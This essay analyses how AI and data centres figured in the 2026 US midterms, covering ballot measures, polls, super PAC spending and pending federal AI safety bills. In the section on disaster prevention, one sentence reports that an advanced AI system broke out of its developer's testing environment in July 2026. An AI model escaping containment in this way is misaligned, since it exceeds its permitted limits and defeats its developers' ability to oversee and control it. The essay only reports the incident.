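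Data centres can bring jobs, investment and property tax. But Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters worried about water, electricity demand, noise, land use and strain on the local grid. Betz (2026) adds concerns about energy bills, local control and AI's effects on the economy in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

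These 41 contests aren't a random sample of American towns. Ohio had 21 of them, including four in the city of Wilmington, and such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already fighting a project. But opposition is also common elsewhere. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that exit polls found large majorities against a local data centre in every state with a competitive Senate race.

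### One restriction at a time

Voters on a ballot measure choose between one restriction and whatever would happen without it, so the result reveals less about their preferences than a ranking of several options would. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 40 prefer a ban on a data centre, then a data centre with conditions, then one without. Another 35 prefer a data centre with conditions, then a ban, then one without conditions. The remaining 25 prefer a data centre without conditions, then one with conditions, then a ban.

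The town would pass either a ban or conditions by 75 to 25 if it voted on that measure alone. In a vote between the two, conditions would beat the ban by 60 to 40. The town could therefore adopt a ban even though most of its voters prefer conditions, just because the people who drafted the measure preferred a ban. The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that real voters may be divided in this way, since support for a ban fell when the alternative was a regulated data centre. Ohio towns passed both bans and conditions in November, but the results don't show which most residents would have chosen.

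These voters also did not have to give up AI, since someone can vote to keep a data centre out of town and still use a chatbot that runs in another state. Her preferences are coherent if she most wants the data centre to exist somewhere else. But if enough towns vote the same way, AI companies may struggle to build anywhere. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), an article in the AI politics publication Transformer, reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. A voter who wants data centres built elsewhere may have to choose between having one nearby and having fewer overall, a choice that no local ballot offered.

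### A major factor for most voters, the top issue for few

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Polls taken before the election seem to contradict this. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when the New York Times and Siena asked people to name the issue that mattered most to their vote, less than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres, while 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

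Both results can be true because the exit poll let voters call any number of issues major, just as respondents can in the surveys that ask about each goal separately. If the 56 percent and the 3 percent describe the same voters, at least 53 percent considered AI or data centres a major factor but thought another issue mattered more. CBS News also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue.

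The exit-poll answers also depend on what voters thought the question was about. Gage describes it as being about AI and data centres, but CBS News and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) both describe it as being about AI data centres. Someone angry about a proposed data centre could have called the issue a major factor without having any opinion on rules for AI models.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the single-issue figures understate the effect of data centres. Voters' main worry about data centres is the price of electricity. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent named AI data centres as the top issue and a plurality named the cost of living, but some of that plurality may have been thinking of power bills that they blame on data centres. This is plausible, but it makes the data centre vote look more like a vote about prices.

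The exit polls also show that people can hold a preference and give it little weight when voting. CBS News reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but many would have done so anyway. A Hart Research exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). That advantage may also reflect party loyalty, because people who have already chosen a party often say it is better on whatever issue a pollster names.

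### Who paid for the AI campaigns

The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over regulation, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and wants federal law to override state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First supports stronger safeguards, and its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Both networks supported candidates from both parties.

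Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

Published totals for this spending differ:

- Transformer's tracker, which Gage uses, had counted $72.3 million by 6 November. Supporters of stricter rules had spent $44.4 million of that and supporters of lighter rules $27.9 million.
- Another tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
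- Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, gives more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but for Leading the Future and Public First alone, and before election day.

The two trackers may include different groups, and figures for individual races also vary by source. Federal filings showed that Leading the Future's network spent $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, while press reports gave a figure of $4.8 million. If Tech Influence Watch used the higher figure, this discrepancy would account for about a quarter of the $6.7 million gap between the trackers' totals. Neither total covers all campaigning on AI. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

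The trackers also cover only part of Leading the Future's money. It launched with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, but Transformer's tracker lists at most $27.9 million in spending by its side. The remaining $50 million or so may have paid for staff and general advertising, or may have been pledged but never received.

By Transformer's figures, supporters of stricter rules outspent their opponents by about 60 percent. Much of the supporters' money came from an AI company. So the results don't look like a public victory over a richer industry.

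The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's main AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. That primary accounted for nearly 30 percent of Tech Influence Watch's total. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

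### Whether voters punished AI's allies

Some observers think voters punished politicians for siding with the AI industry. Newsweek had rated members of Congress from AI "skeptic" to "booster" based on their votes and statements, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. It concludes that boosters were the most likely to lose. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

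Newsweek's conclusion depends on the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, which Newsweek doesn't give. If 80 percent of all House Republicans were boosters and AI made no difference, there would be about a 40 percent chance that 13 or more of the 15 losers were boosters. If only half were boosters, the chance would be less than 1 percent. Republicans in Congress lean towards the booster side on data centres on average, so the true share may be closer to 80 percent than to half.

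A national swing to the Democrats could have produced the same defeats. The party flipped more than 40 House seats and, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), at least seven Senate seats. It also gained a net 262 state legislative seats, and two days after the election Republicans had not gained members in any chamber. GZERO Media's *Three takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result to living costs, the war in Iran and President Trump's deportation policies.

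Leading the Future and Public First each backed candidates from both parties, so their records allow a rough comparison of the explanations. The table covers the general-election candidates Gage names, except those in safe seats such as Scott Wiener's in San Francisco.

| Network | Its Democrats | Its Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First (stricter rules) | 3 of 3 won | 1 of 5 won |

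Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 11 of these 12 candidates, while guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right for only 7. The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future's candidate, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's candidate, Republican Scott Singer.

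Twelve candidates are too few to rule out a modest effect of AI. Hashim counts only Graham's race in South Carolina as competitive for Leading the Future, while Gage counts three. The networks may also have picked candidates who were likely to win or lose for other reasons. But the pattern is hard to explain if voters were mainly rewarding support for regulation. Voters may not have known the candidates' positions, because Curi reports that the two networks' advertisements largely avoided AI.

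Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked candidates over AI, and Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were 10 people. Nine were Republicans and one, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the national swing against Republicans is a poor explanation for his defeat. But a single race with its own local causes is weak evidence that AI was the reason.

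Advertising about data centres doesn't separate the two explanations well either. An NPR analysis published by MPR News (2026) found that Republicans and Democrats were making much the same case, that data centres get too many tax breaks and raise electricity bills. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that the issue gave them little advantage because their opponents had also turned against data centres. Alternatively, Democrats in harder races may have been more willing to try a new line of attack.

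Hashim concludes that, outside some local races and ballot measures, AI does not seem to have decided people's votes. The single-issue polls support this. If the 3 percent of voters who called AI the country's most important problem had all switched from the Republicans to the Democrats because of it, the national margin would have moved by 6 points, since each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. *US mid-terms* (Roberts, 2026) puts the Democrats' lead at about 13 points, so they would still have led by about 7 without those switches. With the New York Times/Siena figure, the margin would have moved by less than 1 point.

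To move more votes than that, AI would have had to influence people who cared more about something else. Hashim and colleagues think it did so to a small extent, by adding to worries about corruption, job losses and electricity bills. They also point out that gun control and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet each has enough single-issue voters to swing elections. For AI to swing elections this way, the few voters who put it first would have to mostly agree with one another and live where races are close. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), a review of the election from the libertarian Cato Institute, also separates AI's role in the election from its role in voters' decisions.

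### Voters and non-voters

Politicians answer to people who vote, but most polls on AI survey all adults. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026) used commercial voter files to identify which of its 2,840 respondents had voted. Of those who voted in the 2024 general election, 59 percent wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, compared with 50 percent of non-voters. Voters were also a little less likely than non-voters to think AI's benefits outweigh its harms (47 percent compared with 52 percent).

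Verasight infers that polls of the general public may understate the pressure on politicians to regulate. The size of the error depends on turnout. If about half of adults vote, as in a typical midterm, a poll of all adults would find about 54 or 55 percent support for significant regulation, compared with 59 percent among voters. A gap that size wouldn't change the conclusion of any major poll on AI regulation. The true gap could be wider, because Verasight describes its respondents as registered voters, and people who never register may differ more from voters than registered nonvoters do.

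The difference is larger among primary voters. Of the people who had voted in a 2024 primary, 71 percent wanted significant regulation, the highest share of any group in the survey. Age may explain part of this, because primary voters tend to be older and, in several other polls, older people support AI rules more. Whatever the reason, a politician whose main threat is a challenger from the same party still has to face these voters.

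Verasight also asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety. Of all respondents, 43 percent chose the companies that develop AI and 28 percent chose the government. This is consistent with the 57 percent who wanted significant regulation, because people can hold companies primarily responsible for safety and still want the government to check on them.

### Local costs and catastrophic risk

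None of the 41 ballot measures concerned the safety of AI models. A local ban would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can train the same model in another county. Someone who cared only about noise or water would have had much more reason to vote for a ban than someone who cared only about catastrophic risk. The results therefore fit the reasons voters gave, which were mostly about bills, land and water.

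Some people may still have used the measures to object to AI as a whole, since a vote on a data centre was the only vote on AI they were offered. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future". But those debates include inequality, the political influence of billionaires and the low taxes that technology firms pay. A voter could be angry about all of these without ever having thought about engineered pathogens or loss of control.

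Catastrophic risk came up in a few campaigns. An advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling for a federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. El-Sayed's victory shows that a candidate can take this position and win a competitive state, at least in a very good year for Democrats. The position itself may not have won any votes, particularly as El-Sayed also tied AI to jobs and affordability.

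Such an effect would be easier to see in a primary, where every candidate belongs to the same party and a national swing can't decide the winner. The New York primary could have tested for it if Lasher had opposed stricter rules. But the top two candidates both campaigned on AI safety, so Democrats who cared about it could vote for either. Both may have thought primary voters wanted this, which would fit Verasight's findings, but the result can't show how many voters would have rejected a candidate who disagreed.

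## What politicians can deliver on catastrophic risk

American voters rank mandatory standards above both a ban and no regulation, yet by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring safety measures for the most advanced AI models. That gap doesn't prove that voters are confused, because governments can fail to do what clear majorities want. Political scientists know several reasons why this happens, and these reasons matter more for some AI policies than for others.

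### Costs that voters can trace

R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that even people who barely follow politics can punish a member of Congress for a cost, but only if they can trace it to that member. They must notice the cost, connect it to something the government did, and see that their own representative played a visible part.

Members who want to pass a costly law can therefore break the chain by delaying the costs, leaving the painful decisions to an agency, or putting the measure in a huge bill that members vote on as a whole. Opponents try to restore the chain, often with help from what Arnold calls an instigator, someone like the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader who shows people what a policy is doing to them.

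To get credit, politicians also need voters to notice a result and trace it to them. According to *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), legislators publicise their work relentlessly because most people could not otherwise trace a policy to their own representative. Preventing a catastrophe earns little credit because voters rarely notice a disaster that was avoided.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on relief and preparedness for floods, storms and earthquakes, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* (Malhotra, 2012) reports that doubling relief payments before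 an election added about half a percentage point to the party's vote. Yet each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle.

Short-sightedness can't be the whole explanation, because even people who ignored everything beyond the next four years would have had reason to reward spending that paid for itself seven times over in that period. Healy and Malhotra suggest other reasons: relief consists mostly of payments to individuals, while a flood wall protects everyone; journalists cover rescues more than drainage; and nobody can see how bad the flood would have been without the wall.

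Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do value prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities wanted more spending on it even if that meant higher taxes or less relief, and still did after reading arguments for putting relief first. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens et al. suspect that voters rarely hear about prevention, and that politicians don't publicise it because they underestimate support for it. They cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

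These findings are compatible, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes and Gilens and colleagues mostly measured preferences. Even voters who would reward prevention can't do so if they haven't heard of the spending. For AI, near misses may help by making a danger visible before it does much damage. In July 2026, the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, promoted a safety bill by pointing out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

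### Demand that falls once governments meet it

Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). When pollsters ask whether government does too much or too little, the answer depends on what people want and on what they already have:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy people prefer, P is the level they get, and R is their demand for more. If P rises and P* stays the same, R falls. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social spending, where support for more spending fell after budgets grew and rose after they shrank.

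To see how this could affect polls on AI, suppose 100 people each have a preferred level of regulation between 0 and 10. The current level is 2, and a new law raises it to 5.

| Preferred level | People | Answer before the law | Answer after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Too much | Too much |
| 2 | 24 | About right | Too much |
| 5 | 33 | Too little | About right |
| 8 | 35 | Too little | Too little |

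The share who say "too little" falls from 68 to 35 percent, and the share who say "too much" rises from 8 to 32 percent. Opponents could claim that support for regulation had halved, even though nobody had changed their mind and 68 of the 100 would still prefer the law to the old level of regulation.

In the thermostatic model, demand for regulation depends on what people believe the government has done. A weak law with an impressive name could therefore reduce demand as much as a strong one, which is a risk for anyone who hopes to pass a modest law first and a better one later. Demand also may not fall at all, because P* may rise as AI becomes more capable. In Navigator's polls, demand for regulation grew between December 2025 and October 2026, even though California's AI safety law took effect during that time. Either people had become more worried by October or few had heard of the law.

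### How often majorities get their way

For *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion in each American state on 39 policies, from abortion to education, and compared the estimates with state law. Greater public support made a state more likely to adopt a policy, but the law matched the majority's view only about half the time.

Both findings can be true if a policy usually needs much more than a bare majority. If states adopted a policy only once 65 percent of their residents supported it, the states with the most support would have the policy, but states with support between 50 and 65 percent would lack a policy that most of their residents wanted.

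Lax and Phillips found that laws matched public opinion more often on issues that get a lot of attention. It is unclear whether AI is such an issue, since most voters in 2026 called AI data centres a major factor in their vote but very few named AI as their top issue. Lax and Phillips also found a better match in states with professional legislatures, where members have more time and staff. California and New York, which passed the first laws on the most advanced models, both have full-time legislatures. This may be a coincidence, since both are also Democratic states and California is home to most of the leading companies.

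### Who picks the alternatives

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much power a person has when they write a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Suppose the law is at 2 on the same scale, and the voter in the middle wants 5 and dislikes rules that are too strict as much as rules that are too lax. She will accept anything between 2 and 8, because all of it is closer to 5 than the current law is. A committee chair who wants a level just under 8 can therefore get it, one who wants 3 can get 3, and one who is happy with 2 can keep the current law by not holding a vote. The law depends on what the chair wants, even though the voter's preferences are the same in all three cases.

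In the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban. Campaigners for a ban would therefore benefit from a vote between a ban and the status quo, while campaigners for standards would benefit from having their own option on the ballot. No regulation lost to both alternatives, so its supporters' best strategy is to prevent a vote. The absence of a law is therefore weak evidence of what the majority would choose.

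### Mandatory standards and review before release

Standards are the easiest of the four policies to defend. The public ranks them first, and most voters support safety tests before release even after reading opponents' objections. The direct cost falls on a few large companies that most people distrust. Delay could also hurt patients, but someone whose medicine arrives a year late is unlikely to know that a safety test was responsible or which senators voted for it. The companies will notice the effects of the standards and can warn voters about red tape and China.

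California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety plan, follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, requires developers to disclose their safety plans and report incidents to a new state office within 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since passed a bill on frontier models (the most advanced ones), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

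Neither the California law nor the New York law requires an official to approve a model before its release, and companies write their own plans. The states have therefore delivered less than the testing voters say they want. The fines are also small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing.

Some federal proposals go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

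The planned SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". By 19 November, its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had published only an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

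By Arnold's reasoning, emergency powers suit politicians because they burden few people until somebody uses them, and the official who gives the order then takes most of the blame. That blame is a weakness in a real emergency, since the official would have to shut down a product with millions of users over a danger most of them couldn't see.

### Preemption

The public has no clear preference on whether federal AI law should override state law. More people want the federal government to lead than want the states to, but a third told Annenberg they were not sure. People can also want the federal government to lead without wanting to cancel state laws. In a May 2025 survey of likely voters cited in Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, more than 70 percent favoured a role for both state and federal regulators.

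Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws argue that companies cannot comply with fifty different sets of rules. Opponents reply that preemption removes protections that already exist. Which side politicians fear more seems to depend on how visible their vote is. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban. On 1 July, the Senate voted separately on the ban and removed it by 99 to 1. Some of the 99 had supported the ban until they knew they would lose, so the total exaggerates the opposition. But the vote still fits Arnold's theory that members of Congress avoid imposing burdens that voters can trace to them.

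Republicans tried again that November to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also promised action in Congress, but Congress had not acted when Leicht looked ahead to 2026 in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*. Since then, members of both parties have proposed combining federal rules with different treatment of state laws.

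| Proposal in 2026 | Main duties for developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Plan for catastrophic risks, report incidents | Blocks laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Manage risks, report incidents, undergo independent audits | Blocks fewer laws than the June draft |
| SAFE AI Act (November outline) | Follow safety frameworks, report incidents, accept outside checks | Lets states set stronger rules |

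Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the June draft would have left states free to regulate how people use AI. The draft's effect on existing laws was open to interpretation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a sponsor, said it would override a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could also override three state laws on frontier developers. Industry groups, civil society groups and unions all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

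The sponsors responded with the FRONTIER Act, which would apply uniform national standards mainly to the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that the bill would preempt state law and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

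According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, the same day as the SAFE AI outline, with the full text to follow. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Control over which bills get a vote could decide which approach wins. Many members of Congress may prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed (the SAFE AI Act) to a uniform standard (the FRONTIER Act), and either one to no federal law. They would vote for the FRONTIER Act if it were the only bill on the floor, but not if they could have the SAFE AI Act instead. A Californian might rank the options differently, because she would still have SB 53 without a federal law. TensorFeed, an AI news site, argued that the June draft would have replaced binding state duties with weaker federal ones for three years.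 Polls that compare standards with no regulation can't settle this dispute, because both sides propose standards.

### A slowdown

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, and a slowdown would probably beat any other pace of development in a head-to-head vote. In September 2026, leaders of companies that build frontier models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump objected that a slowdown would give China an advantage.

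A company can ask for a slowdown without hypocrisy while it keeps working at full speed. If it slows down alone, it loses customers and staff to its rivals, so it may most prefer a rule that binds everyone, and still prefer racing to slowing down alone. Its support for a slowdown also weakens the argument that companies couldn't comply with one, though smaller rivals may suspect that the leaders want to protect their lead.

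The government response relied on promises. On 29 September, company executives signed a White House accord that emphasised company-run safeguards, outside audits and board oversight. Franzen reports that the accord left open later legislation but created no regulator.

The costs of a slowdown are much easier to trace than those of a safety test. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) describes a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the midterms and connects it to the change in Congress. Many Americans own such shares through their pensions. If prices fell on the day the Senate passed a slowdown, they would see the loss, know the cause and could look up how their senators had voted. Opponents could also cite every new Chinese model as proof of the damage, whether or not the law had anything to do with it.

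A bill would also need Trump's signature or two thirds of both chambers. Democrats will control both chambers from January but are far short of two thirds. A federal slowdown before 2029 therefore depends on many Republicans breaking with Trump or on Trump changing his position. Public disapproval may not persuade Trump, who can't run for president again. A bill that slows development only after a model fails a test or causes an incident would be easier to enact, because it delays nothing when it passes and gives opponents less to criticize.

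### International agreement

Support for international agreement depends more on wording than support for the other policies. Americans favour shared safety standards, even after reading that China might ignore them, but only about a third support cooperation that requires giving up American control. Opponents can say that foreigners would govern American technology or that China would cheat, and most Americans already doubt that China would comply.

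On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

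That framing should appeal to Americans, about 8 in 10 of whom say it is highly important for their government to keep AI under human control. Countries would agree on what humans must control without handing control to one another. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so neither would have to accept limits that the other had not helped write. But a compact vague enough for both countries to sign might not restrain them. Disclosure and outside checks would build trust only if governments could verify them.

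Members of Congress have little power to bring such an agreement about, because the president decides whether to negotiate and can refuse to sign. Congress can pass domestic rules that a later agreement could copy, though opponents would say those rules bind only Americans in the meantime.

### Why Congress has not acted

California and New York passed AI safety laws while Congress did not, so a factor that applies equally to all three can't explain the difference by itself.

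Voter inconsistency is a poor explanation for the lack of standards, because the majority's ranking contains no cycle and Republican voters support standards too. Inconsistency matters more for international agreement, where opponents can change what the majority supports by describing the policy differently. Many people have no opinion on preemption.

Politicians can ignore the majority on AI without much risk because voters care more about other issues. That gives the same freedom to a governor who wants a safety law and a president who doesn't, so it doesn't explain why some politicians choose to ignore the majority. Leicht warned that attention to AI was growing without being tied to a policy and might fade. The local votes on data centres, by contrast, gave people something specific to vote on.

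Lobbying has some effect. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on direct lobbying, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One in Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*. The article quotes the technology critic Molly White, who sees the industry's election spending mainly as a warning to other politicians. That warning can work even if the candidate the spending targets would have lost anyway, so election results understate its influence.

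Campaign spending can also backfire. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Alex Bores was polling in single digits in a New York primary until Leading the Future began attacking him (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But Bores still lost, and Calvin was on Bores' side of the debate.

Both of the main AI super PACs support some safeguards, and preemption is one of their largest disagreements, as CNBC reports. Leading the Future cites its support for New York's law as evidence that it doesn't oppose state rules. So lobbying may do more to shape safety rules than to prevent them. For example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, initiated the discussions on the White House accord and circulated language that became part of the text, according to Semafor reporting that Franzen cites.

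Distrust of both parties weakens politicians' reward for acting on AI. Labow reports that in September, 39 percent of adults said they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Another 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans, a gap small enough to be chance. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who wants regulation, told the AP that she didn't expect Democrats to do any better than Trump. A voter like her won't reward politicians for promising to act, though she might if they get results. Distrust also gives each party a chance to win over voters neither has convinced. The sponsors of all the main federal bills have found partners in the other party, so voters don't have to trust just one.

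The best explanation for the lack of a slowdown is that leaders disagree with the public. Trump openly opposes one, and 67 percent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. Many in Congress also prioritized the race with China, which R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* called the dominant congressional concern about AI. Some politicians may have misjudged their voters, as the state legislators did on disaster prevention. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI by comparing politicians' guesses about their constituents' views with polls.

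Leaders' disagreement over mandatory standards is narrower. Members of both parties have proposed rules for the same few companies, and they mainly disagree about whether states may add requirements of their own. Voters have given politicians little guidance on that question, and each side would rather wait than let the other's version become law.

The new House majority can investigate without the agreement of the president or the Senate. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena documents and witnesses, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it, but members of committees that already oversee AI could resist losing some of their authority. Hearings alone would not make any model safer, but they could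 play the part of Arnold's instigator by showing voters which risks companies have found and which politicians have tried to reduce them.

### Would support survive a real law?

Vague public demands leave politicians a lot of freedom. Voters want somebody competent to keep AI safe, but few have a view on how often auditors should visit a laboratory or how large a model must be before the rules apply. A legislator can therefore choose between a federal minimum and a uniform standard, or between audits and government tests, without going against the stated wishes of most constituents. Explaining every uncertainty may not help politicians, since a balanced political statement about AI and jobs made people less willing to sign a petition.

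The opposing argument is that voters agree only because they haven't had to face the drawbacks of limits on AI. Pollsters rarely tell respondents how long a delay would last, and support for limits fell sharply after one set of questions about China. Arnold thought that sensible legislators anticipate this problem by considering both what voters think now and what they might come to think if a future opponent ran advertisements about the legislator's vote.

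Public support is more likely to collapse for some policies than for others. Audits and incident reports would burden the public only slightly and in ways that are hard to trace, so opponents would have trouble turning people against them. A long slowdown in AI development could cause visible losses within weeks, while people would not see its main benefit, the prevention of a disaster. An international agreement could lose support before taking effect if opponents persuaded people that it surrendered American control.

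After a law passes, demand for more regulation should fall even if the law is popular, as Wlezien's thermostat model predicts. Politicians will need to distinguish this from a collapse in support. They can't do that with the usual question, whether government regulates AI too much or too little, because the answers would shift in both cases. Pollsters should ask whether people want to strengthen, keep or repeal the law. In the example of 100 voters, only 32 would choose repeal. If a majority chose it after a real law took effect, voters would have decided that the law wasn't worth its drawbacks.
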